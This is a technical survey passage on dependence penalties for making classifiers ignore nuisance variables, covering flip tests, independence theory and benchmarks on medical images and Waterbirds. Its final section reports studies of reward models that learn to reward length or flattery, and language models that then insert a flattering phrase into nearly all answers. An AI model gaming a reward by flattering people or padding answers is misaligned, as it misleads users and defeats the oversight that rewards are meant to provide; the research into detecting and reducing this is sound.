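Changing the background directly tests whether predictions depend on it. For the artificial bird photographs, this means pasting the same cut-out bird onto the other kind of background and counting how often the predicted label flips. Veitch and colleagues also recorded the average absolute change in the predicted probability, which captures changes too small to flip the label. Without the absolute value, increases and decreases could cancel in the average.

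Some predictions may flip because of the editing itself. To control for this, one can replace one water scene with another and subtract the resulting flip rate. The number of edited cases also limits the conclusion. If none of 300 predictions flip, the true flip rate is below about 1% with 95% confidence.

The edit also has to change the nuisance without changing anything else that matters. This is easy with cut-out birds but hard with chest X-rays, where an edit that changes the patient's apparent sex might also change the signs of disease. In text, the adjective swaps that Veitch and colleagues used preserve the sentence structure but cover only some of the ways a review can express sentiment.

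### Why independence does not limit flips

Editing is difficult, but an independence test cannot replace it. Fawkes and Evans (2023) proved in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance* that passing such a test does not guarantee a low flip rate.

Let Z be 1 on water and 0 on land, let U be 0 or 1 according to a fair coin toss for each photograph, and let the prediction be Z XOR U. The prediction is 1 ("waterbird") when exactly one of Z and U is 1, and 0 ("landbird") otherwise.

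| Coin U | Prediction on land | Prediction on water |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Landbird | Waterbird |
| 1 | Waterbird | Landbird |

Suppose a classifier uses a fair coin flip and the background to label each bird. On heads, it predicts "waterbird" if the background is water and "landbird" if it is land. On tails, it does the opposite. Half the predictions on either background are "waterbird", so the prediction is independent of the background. If the coin is unrelated to the kind of bird, the prediction is also independent of the background within each kind. But changing the background while keeping the same coin result always flips the prediction.

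A network can use a feature of the photograph in place of the coin, such as the direction the bird faces. Suppose half the birds of each kind face left, and a model answers "waterbird" for birds facing right on water or left on land. If its representation contains only this answer, HSIC is zero and no probe can recover the background. If the representation also records which way the bird faces, a probe can combine that with the answer and recover the background perfectly.

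For the general case, Fawkes and Evans sort photographs by how the prediction responds to the background. When the prediction and the background are both binary, there are four possibilities. The columns of the next table show three models that make the same share of "waterbird" predictions on each background.

| Response to the background | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always "landbird" | 50% | 25% | 0% |
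| Always "waterbird" | 50% | 25% | 0% |
| "Waterbird" on water only | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| "Waterbird" on land only | 0% | 25% | 50% |
| Share of "waterbird" on either background | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Predictions that flip | 0% | 50% | 100% |

Data with one background per bird cannot distinguish these models. If we add other variables that are independent of everything, every possible independence holds, yet the flip rate can still be anything from 0% to 100%, so no set of independences can bound it.

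Fawkes and Evans also proved that, among discrete causal models that satisfy the required independences, those with exact invariance have measure zero. Picking an exactly invariant model at random is like picking a random number between 0 and 1 and getting exactly ½. However, this result applies only to a flip rate of exactly zero. Models with very low flip rates do not have measure zero, and training does not pick models at random.

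Accuracy limits how often a model's prediction can flip when only the background changes, which independence does not. The bird stays the same, so if the prediction flips, one of the two answers is wrong. A model that misclassifies 5% of waterbirds on each background can therefore flip on at most 10% of them. For the blurry-shape model, which is wrong 15% of the time, the limit is 30%. This assumes that the model has the same error rate on edited photographs as on real photographs with the same background, which is reasonable if backgrounds were assigned without regard to each bird's appearance.

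Despite the theorem, the matching penalty reduced the flip rate to 1.4% in Veitch and colleagues' test with planted suffixes. A plausible explanation is that a coin-like feature does not improve predictions, so training is unlikely to combine it with the nuisance when discarding the nuisance is a simpler way to lower the penalty.

The flip rates show that independence penalties can reduce flips, but a low penalty is not a substitute for counting them. The rates come from one language model and a few kinds of edit, and the mismatched penalty made predictions more sensitive to sentiment in one of the tasks. Veitch and colleagues also warn that the nuisance may take values in deployment that never occurred in training, or may share an unrecorded cause with the input. In either case, independence in the available data does not rule out an effect of the nuisance.

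### Test sets with different links

Testing the remaining claim, that accuracy holds after the shift, requires data in which the link between label and nuisance differs from the one in training. A balanced test set has no link, and an inverted one reverses it. Müller and Berens built both by sampling from existing test images. In their training data, 95% of images had one of two combinations of label and nuisance, while in the inverted sets 95% had one of the two combinations that were rare in training.

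One of their tasks was to detect fluid around the lungs in chest X-rays, with the patient's sex as the nuisance. The ordinarily trained model had an AUC of 0.79 on both the collection's standard test set and the balanced one, but 0.46, slightly worse than chance, on the inverted set. The low score on the inverted set suggests that the model relied on sex. The equal scores on the other two sets did not rule this out, because the standard test set lacked the strong link between sex and fluid that they had created in the training data, which made it a poor baseline.

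An inverted set can also mislead. The next table compares two bird models. One uses the background as evidence for the bird usually found there, and the other uses it as evidence against that bird, as might happen after overcorrection. The groups are the four combinations of bird and background, and each model is equally accurate on both kinds of bird.

| Model | 90% matching | Balanced | 10% matching | Worst group |
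|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uses only the shape | 85% | 85% | 85% | 85% |
| Leans on the background | 95.4% | 85% | 74.6% | 72% |
| Leans against the background | 74.6% | 85% | 95.4% | 72% |

The models look equally good on the balanced set, and the inverted set favours the one that counts the background as evidence against its usual label. Veitch and colleagues avoid this problem by testing each model on a series of sets that vary the strength of the link between label and background while keeping the label frequencies fixed.

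Reporting the accuracy of each of the four groups is more efficient. The accuracy on any mixture is the average of these four, weighted by each group's share, so it can be calculated without discarding photographs to create that mixture, and it is never lower than the accuracy of the worst group. An AUC has to be computed separately for each mixture, because it also compares cases from different groups.

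Worst-group accuracy is less precise than overall accuracy because the worst group may contain few cases. With 100 photographs in a group, an accuracy of 85% has a standard error of 3.6 percentage points. Taking the minimum also biases the estimate downward. If the true accuracy were 85% in each of four groups of 100 photographs, the lowest measured accuracy would average about 81%.

The guarantee covers only changes in the mixture of groups. If a new lake has reeds that hide the birds' feet, accuracy could fall in every group, and resampling the old photographs would not reveal the drop. Testing for such a change requires photographs from the new lake.

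## How penalties compare with rebalancing and adversarial training

Dependence penalties take more tuning and checking than some other methods that also use recorded nuisance values. The simplest of these methods is rebalancing, which has the same aim as reweighting but samples rare combinations of label and nuisance more often instead of giving them larger weights. Müller and Berens compared rebalancing with adversarial training and three dependence penalties, and also combined it with each.

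### A benchmark on digits, X-rays and retinal scans

They used three data sets, each with two labels and two nuisance values.

| Data | Label | Nuisance | Images available for training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morpho-MNIST, handwritten digits | 0–4 or 5–9 | Thin or thick strokes | 39,980 |
| CheXpert, chest X-rays | Fluid around the lungs | Sex | 100,014 |
| OCT, scans of the retina | Drusen (small deposits) | Artificial filter | 59,756 |

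The filter weakens a narrow band of spatial frequencies to imitate scanner noise. The researchers selected training images from each collection so that the label and the nuisance agreed in 95% of them, while each label and each nuisance value appeared in about half.

Every encoder reduced an image to four numbers. Adversarial training used all four for the label. The other methods reserved two for the label and two for the nuisance variable. Three penalties discouraged dependence between these pairs: distance correlation, mutual information estimated by a second network (MINE), and MMD.

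The next table shows the AUROC for the label on the inverted test sets, where label and nuisance agree in only 5% of images. It also shows leakage, which is how often a nearest-neighbour classifier recovers the nuisance from the label's half of the representation, or from the whole representation for models trained adversarially. The leakage test uses balanced data, so chance is 50%.

| Training | Digits, AUROC | X-rays, AUROC | Retina, AUROC | Digits, leakage | X-rays, leakage | Retina, leakage |
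|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.88 | 0.46 | 0.74 | 80% | 85% | 84% |
| Rebalancing | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.90 | 84% | 67% | 80% |
| Adversarial | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.93 | 59% | 69% | 76% |
| Adversarial, rebalanced | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 55% | 61% | 65% |
| Distance correlation | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.88 | 64% | 76% | 77% |
| Distance correlation, rebalanced | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.98 | 52% | 54% | 55% |
| Mutual information | 0.98 | 0.85 | 0.97 | 48% | 52% | 53% |
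| Mutual information, rebalanced | 0.97 | 0.84 | 0.97 | 52% | 50% | 54% |
| MMD between halves | 0.91 | 0.49 | 0.82 | 72% | 82% | 88% |
| MMD between halves, rebalanced | 0.97 | 0.77 | 0.93 | 98% | 60% | 96% |

Rebalancing alone achieved most of the improvement in AUROC. Adding a distance correlation penalty raised AUROC by another 0.01 on the digits and X-rays, which is less than the 0.04 to 0.05 by which the X-ray results varied between the five training folds. On the retinal scans, where the nuisance was artificial, the penalty raised AUROC from 0.90 to 0.98.

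The penalty made a clearer difference to leakage. After rebalancing alone, the nuisance was still easy to recover from the label's half, especially on the digits and retinal scans. Adding the distance correlation penalty brought leakage close to chance on all three data sets. The penalty may therefore add little for someone who needs only accurate predictions, but more for someone who will reuse the representation.

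Adversarial training did well on the digits and retinal scans but poorly on the X-rays, where even combining it with rebalancing scored 0.12 lower than rebalancing alone. Adding the adversary therefore reduced performance. Jones and colleagues had also found that adversarial removal often lowered performance on medical images.

The methods differed less on the other test sets. On the standard retinal test set, which has no filtered images, every method scored at least 0.98. On the balanced retinal test set, ordinary training scored 0.92, rebalancing 0.96, and rebalancing with distance correlation 0.99. On both the standard and balanced X-ray test sets, rebalancing raised the score from 0.79 to 0.88, and adding distance correlation didn't change it.

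All these encoders have outputs with unusually few dimensions. Dependence is harder to detect in more dimensions, so the penalties may work less well in ordinary networks.

### Why distance correlation needs rebalancing

On the X-rays, the distance correlation penalty scored 0.49 without rebalancing and 0.85 with it. A likely reason is that the penalty is marginal and conflicts with the link between the label and the nuisance variable in the training data, as in the bird example.

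Suppose the representation works as intended, with one half recording only the disease and the other only the patient's sex. Disease and sex agree in 95% of the training images, so their correlation is 0.9. For two binary variables, distance correlation equals the absolute value of the ordinary correlation, so it is also 0.9. If the model takes the shortcut and both halves record only sex, the distance correlation is 1. Switching from the shortcut to the intended solution therefore lowers the penalty by only 10%, and lowering it to zero would make at least one half useless for its task. After rebalancing, the intended solution has a distance correlation of 0, while the shortcut still has 1.

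The mutual information penalty is also marginal, yet it worked without rebalancing. This may be because it falls more when the model switches to the intended solution. Mutual information is 1 bit when both halves record sex and 0.71 bits for the intended solution, a fall of 29%. Differences in tuning and training time could also explain the result, and Müller and Berens do not isolate the cause.

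### How to read the MMD scores

Rebalancing with the MMD penalty gave the worst leakage in the benchmark, 98% on the digits and 96% on the retinal scans. Müller and Berens suggest that kernel measures may be sensitive to how the features are distributed. However, this penalty checks whether the two halves have the same distribution, not whether they are independent.

Their formula even slightly favours identical halves. When it compares cases within one half, it leaves out each case's similarity with itself. When it compares the two halves, it includes the similarity between the two halves of the same case. Suppose the halves are identical, different cases have an average similarity of a, and the batch contains N cases. The estimate is then

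2a − 2 · [(N − 1)a + 1] / N = −2(1 − a) / N.

The estimate averages zero for independent halves with the same distribution. With a = 0.7 and the X-ray batch size of 50, it is −0.012 for identical halves, so they incur a lower penalty than independent ones. An encoder can therefore lower the penalty by copying the nuisance into the label's half, which would explain the high leakage.

The poor scores are therefore not evidence against the usual MMD penalty, which compares the representations of cases with different nuisance values, such as men and women. Makar and colleagues used that penalty with weights on CheXpert and improved accuracy under shift. The scores are also not evidence against HSIC, which the benchmark did not test. The closest method it tested is distance correlation, since squared distance covariance is HSIC with a distance-based kernel. Distance correlation worked after rebalancing,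 so it is plausible that HSIC would too.

*SCL-GNN* (Zhang and Dai, 2026) doesn't fill this gap. It studies graph networks, which classify the nodes of a network, such as papers linked by citations. Its penalty applies HSIC to a node's representation and the model's own class scores, so it involves no recorded nuisance. The study compares its method with four other robust methods but not with an ordinarily trained graph network, and it doesn't test the HSIC term alone, so the results don't show that HSIC caused the method's higher accuracy.

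### The strength of the link and the cost of training

Ordinary training often lost little performance when the label and nuisance were less strongly linked in the training data. On the digits, no method substantially beat ordinary training on the inverted test set until label and nuisance agreed in more than 85% of training cases. At 98% agreement, the best methods improved the AUROC by about 0.25 to 0.30, while distance correlation without rebalancing improved it by only about 0.10. On the retinal scans, gains appeared at around 90% to 93% agreement and reached 0.40 to 0.50 at 98%.

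On the X-rays, by contrast, several methods already helped at 70% to 85%. Adversarial training without rebalancing got worse above 90%, but the rebalanced version remained stable up to 98%. Whether a remedy helps therefore depends on the nuisance and the task as well as the strength of the link.

The methods differed most in training time. On the X-rays, ordinary training took 6 minutes to converge, rebalancing took 2, and rebalancing with distance correlation took 3. The mutual information penalty took 52 minutes alone and 23 with rebalancing. On the digits, it took 501 minutes alone, compared with 3 for rebalancing with distance correlation. These times come from one older graphics card, so their ratios matter more than the exact values. When the data were rebalanced, distance correlation gave similar accuracy and leakage to the mutual information penalty in a fraction of the training time.

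This changes the practical advice from the group's earlier benchmark, in which Müller and colleagues (2024) tested the digits and X-rays without MMD and without combining rebalancing with any other method. The inverted X-ray results were as follows.

| Training | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.46 | 0.46 |
| Rebalancing | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| Adversarial | 0.67 | 0.64 |
| Distance correlation | 0.53 | 0.49 |
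| Distance correlation, rebalanced | – | 0.85 |
| Mutual information | 0.88 | 0.85 |

In the earlier results, mutual information looked like the best choice and distance correlation looked nearly useless on X-rays. The later results show that distance correlation needed rebalancing, and the advantage of mutual information over rebalancing falls from 0.08 to 0.01. The studies also used different networks, a ResNet-50 in 2024 and a ResNet-18 in 2026, so small differences between the columns mean little.

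The 2024 study also tested the models on held-out X-rays with the same 95% link as the training data. The mutual information penalty lowered the AUROC on these images to 0.938, from 0.985 with ordinary training.

### Group-robust training and last-layer retraining

Two other remedies use recorded values of the nuisance variable without measuring how much the representation depends on it. Group-robust training, usually called GroupDRO, minimises the loss of whichever group, such as waterbirds on land, currently has the highest loss. Last-layer retraining, also called deep feature reweighting, trains a network normally, freezes the encoder and fits a new final layer on data with equal numbers from each group.

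*BiasFlow* (Deng, Lin and Yang, 2026) added a penalty to each of these methods and to ordinary training. The penalty is the squared distance between the two nuisance groups' average representations within each label, averaged over the labels and divided by the number of dimensions. Apart from the scaling, this is a conditional MMD with a linear kernel, so it compares only averages.

The next table shows worst-group accuracy without and with the penalty, averaged over three runs. In CelebA, the task is to recognise blond hair, and the nuisance is sex. In UrbanCars, the task is to distinguish urban cars from country cars, and the nuisances are the background and another object in the picture.

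| Training | Waterbirds | CelebA | UrbanCars |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.0% → 83.2% | 43.9% → 54.6% | 56.7% → 82.7% |
| Group-robust | 88.8% → 89.9% | 86.3% → 88.0% | 74.1% → 87.5% |
| Last-layer retraining | 91.3% → 91.4% | 80.6% → 81.9% | 78.1% → 83.9% |

On Waterbirds, the penalty barely improved last-layer retraining. Ordinary training with the penalty did much worse than either of the other methods without it on Waterbirds and CelebA, but better than both on UrbanCars.

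There are reasons for some caution about the UrbanCars gains. The researchers chose those models by average validation accuracy, which favours reliance on the nuisance, but chose the Waterbirds and CelebA models by worst-group accuracy, and they warn that this difference can distort comparisons. They also report identical average and worst-group accuracy for group-robust training on UrbanCars, so one of the two figures may be a copying error.

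*Change is Hard* (2023), an older benchmark, suggests why changing the representation may be unnecessary. It tested 20 methods on 12 data sets, training over 10,000 models. On data with spurious correlations, balancing the data only for the final layer raised worst-group accuracy by 8.1 percentage points over ordinary training, while balancing it only for the encoder lowered accuracy by 0.3 points. If ordinary training has already learned the features that identify the class, a new final layer can give them more weight. On data where some attribute values were rare, balancing for the encoder raised accuracy by 1.1 points, and balancing for the final layer did not help.

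In the same benchmark, when no nuisance labels were available, worst-group accuracy averaged 59.9% for ordinary training, 64.5% for group-robust training and 66.2% for last-layer retraining. Methods that normally balance groups used the class labels instead. But in 2026, *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* found that group-robust training usually did better than last-layer retraining, probably because it can change every layer, though it also took more computation. Neither method is reliably better, so both are worth trying before adding a penalty.

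### When someone trains a new final layer

A model's final layer can be robust even when its representation still contains the nuisance. Deng and colleagues tested this by freezing the CelebA encoders and training new final layers on the original, unbalanced data. After group-robust training, worst-group accuracy was 86.3% with the original final layer but 40.7% with the new one, about the same as for an ordinary encoder (40.0%). With the penalty, the new final layer reached 64.1%. The penalty also reduced a linear probe's accuracy at recovering sex from 92.5% to 72.2%, so it removed some of the information but left much of it.

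Further training of the whole network removed that protection. After 30 more passes of ordinary training on the unbalanced data, the group-robust model scored 42.6% without the penalty and 44.4% with it. The penalty helped more after last-layer retraining, where the model scored 43.7% without it and 63.5% with it, but the score with the penalty varied by 12.7 points between runs.

The penalty also removed information that another task might need. After group-robust training, a probe predicted whether someone was wearing lipstick with 88.4% accuracy, compared with 67.8% when training included the penalty. Lipstick is strongly associated with sex in CelebA, so this is the same problem that arises when a nuisance influences useful features.

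Group-robust training also left the nuisance in the representation in another recent experiment. *eXplaining to Learn (eX2L)* (2026) reports results on the hard version of Spawrious, a collection of dog pictures with misleading backgrounds. The linear MMD between backgrounds was 143.9 for the ordinary encoder and 128.4 for the group-robust one. Yet group-robust training had slightly higher average accuracy than adversarial training, 77.7% to about 76.8%. A method based on visual explanations of the predictions reached 82.2%, so there were other ways to improve accuracy besides removing the nuisance from the whole representation.

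### New sources of data and large pretrained models

In domain generalisation, a model is trained on data from several sources, called domains, and tested on a new one. Penalties can make representations similar across domains, with the domain as the nuisance variable. A new domain is a harder test than a change in the proportions of known groups, because it can have new features.

On DomainNet, a collection of images in six styles, *Connecting Domains and Contrasting Samples* (2025) lists average accuracies of 44.0% for ordinary training, 41.5% for CORAL (the covariance-matching penalty), 38.3% for adversarial training and 23.4% for MMD. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) gives the same MMD figure with an uncertainty of 9.5 points, compared with 0.1 for CORAL and adversarial training, so some MMD runs probably failed outright. Both works reprint older benchmark results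 for the penalties.

Better tuning narrows the gap but gives penalties little advantage. When researchers chose the settings using labelled data from the test source, MMD beat ordinary training by 0.3 points on VLCS, a combination of four photograph collections, and by 0.5 points on PACS. A new user would not normally have those labels. *Common Principal Component Networks for Domain Generalization* (2026) repeated the comparison for CORAL with a ResNet-50. CORAL scored 1.1 points higher than ordinary training on VLCS (75.6% to 74.5%) and 1.2 points lower on PACS (82.9% to 84.1%).

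The results are similar with large pretrained models. *Harmonizing and Merging Source Models for CLIP-based Domain Generalization* (2025) reports experiments on CLIP, a 2021 model trained on hundreds of millions of captioned images. Ordinary training on the sources raised CLIP's accuracy from 70.3% to 74.3%, and adding an MMD penalty raised it only to 74.6%. Merging models trained on different sources reached 79.0%.

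To find out where the accuracy of CLIP-based methods comes from, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024), in *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, measured how closely CLIP's representation of each test image matched that of the correct label's text before any further training. After the models were trained on other sources, their accuracy was almost perfect for well-matched images and could be close to zero for badly matched ones. All the methods they evaluated did poorly on the badly matched images, and recent methods did no better on them than older ones. A high benchmark score may therefore reflect what the model learned in pretraining more than the remedy added afterwards.

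Removing a nuisance from a pretrained model's representations can make the model perform worse. On UrbanCars, *Rethinking Post-hoc Debiasing of Large Pretrained Models* (2026) tested methods that use a language model to identify the nuisance and then remove it from frozen CLIP representations. These methods did worse than a linear classifier trained on the unaltered representations, even when given correct descriptions of the nuisances. They rely on text rather than a recorded nuisance variable, so the result is not direct evidence against dependence penalties, but it shows that comparisons should include a simple classifier trained on the original representation.

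### Length and flattery in reward models

Dependence penalties have a newer use in training language models. Developers often train a reward model to predict which of two answers people prefer, then train the language model to write answers that get high rewards. If people tend to choose long or flattering answers, the reward model may reward length or flattery itself, and the language model will learn to write longer or more flattering answers.

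Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Reward Hacking*, adapted the penalty of Veitch and colleagues to this problem. For length, they sort the answers into bins and minimise

preference error + λ · Σ MMD(rewards in bin m, rewards in bin m′),

where the sum covers all pairs of bins. This is the marginal version. The conditional version makes the comparison separately among the preferred and the rejected answers.

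In their flattery experiment, each prompt contained a question, a correct answer and a remark that the user was unsure about the answer. The researchers added a known nuisance, the phrase "Yes, you are right.", to the preferred answer in 80% of pairs and to the rejected answer in the other 20%. They trained a Llama-3 8B language model with each reward model and sampled 50 answers to every test prompt. The table shows the share of prompts for which all 50 answers contained the phrase, averaged over three runs.

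| Reward model | Prompts with the phrase in every answer |
|---|---|
| No penalty | 92.7% |
| Marginal penalty | 62.6% |
| Conditional penalty | 19.8% |

The large difference between the penalties agrees with the earlier theory. Wang and colleagues derive the marginal penalty from a graph in which the nuisance affects people's preferences. In this experiment, however, they placed the phrase according to which answer was preferred, so the label caused the nuisance and the conditional penalty is the right one. As in the bird example, the marginal penalty works against a model that correctly judges only the quality of the answers.

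The comparison leaves out rebalancing, which would be easy here. Giving the pairs weights of 0.625 and 2.5 would make the phrase equally common in preferred and rejected answers and leave an effective sample size of 64% of the data. Without that baseline, we can't tell how much of the improvement requires a penalty.

Whether the marginal or the conditional penalty worked better also depended on the task. In one test, the researchers altered collections of reviews so that every positive review mentioned a particular concept, such as food. The conditional penalty was more accurate than the marginal one in most comparisons on Yelp restaurant reviews and in all of them on Amazon shoe reviews. On IMDB film reviews that mentioned the concept, accuracy averaged 57.6% with the conditional penalty, 73.9% with no penalty and 88.0% with the marginal penalty. An accuracy of 57.6% is low for telling positive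 reviews from negative ones, so the conditional penalty may have been too strong or training may have gone wrong.

Wang and colleagues report their length results only as plots. Language models trained with the penalised rewards won more comparisons than those trained with an ordinary reward model and an explicit length penalty. As λ increased, the reward model ranked shorter answers higher. This reduces a bias towards long answers, but a strong enough bias towards short ones would also make the reward depend on length.

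*Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) measures dependence on length differently. It trains a second model to predict the reward from the answer's length, and trains the reward model to predict people's preferences while minimising the absolute correlation between its rewards and those predictions. Training alternates between the two models every eight steps. Because the second model can learn a curve, the method can detect a reward that rises with length and then falls, which an ordinary correlation with length might miss. But even a perfect second model would detect only changes in the average reward, not changes in its spread.

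The reported reductions vary widely. *Eliminating Inductive Bias in Reward Models with Information-Theoretic Guidance* (2025) lowered the correlation between reward and length from 0.533 to 0.468, the lowest of the methods it compared. In a linear fit, length then accounted for 22% of the variance in rewards, down from 28%. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* (2026) separates the representation into causal and non-causal parts. Its average reward for preferred answers to mathematics problems varied little with length, with a standard deviation of 0.03 across length bins. The two results use different data and measures, so they do not show which method is better.

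Some remaining correlation between length and reward may be legitimate, because longer answers sometimes contain more correct reasoning, just as enthusiastic reviews can contain more useful detail. A fairer test would compare the rewards for long and short answers of equal quality, and measure whether the language model trained on those rewards gives better answers.
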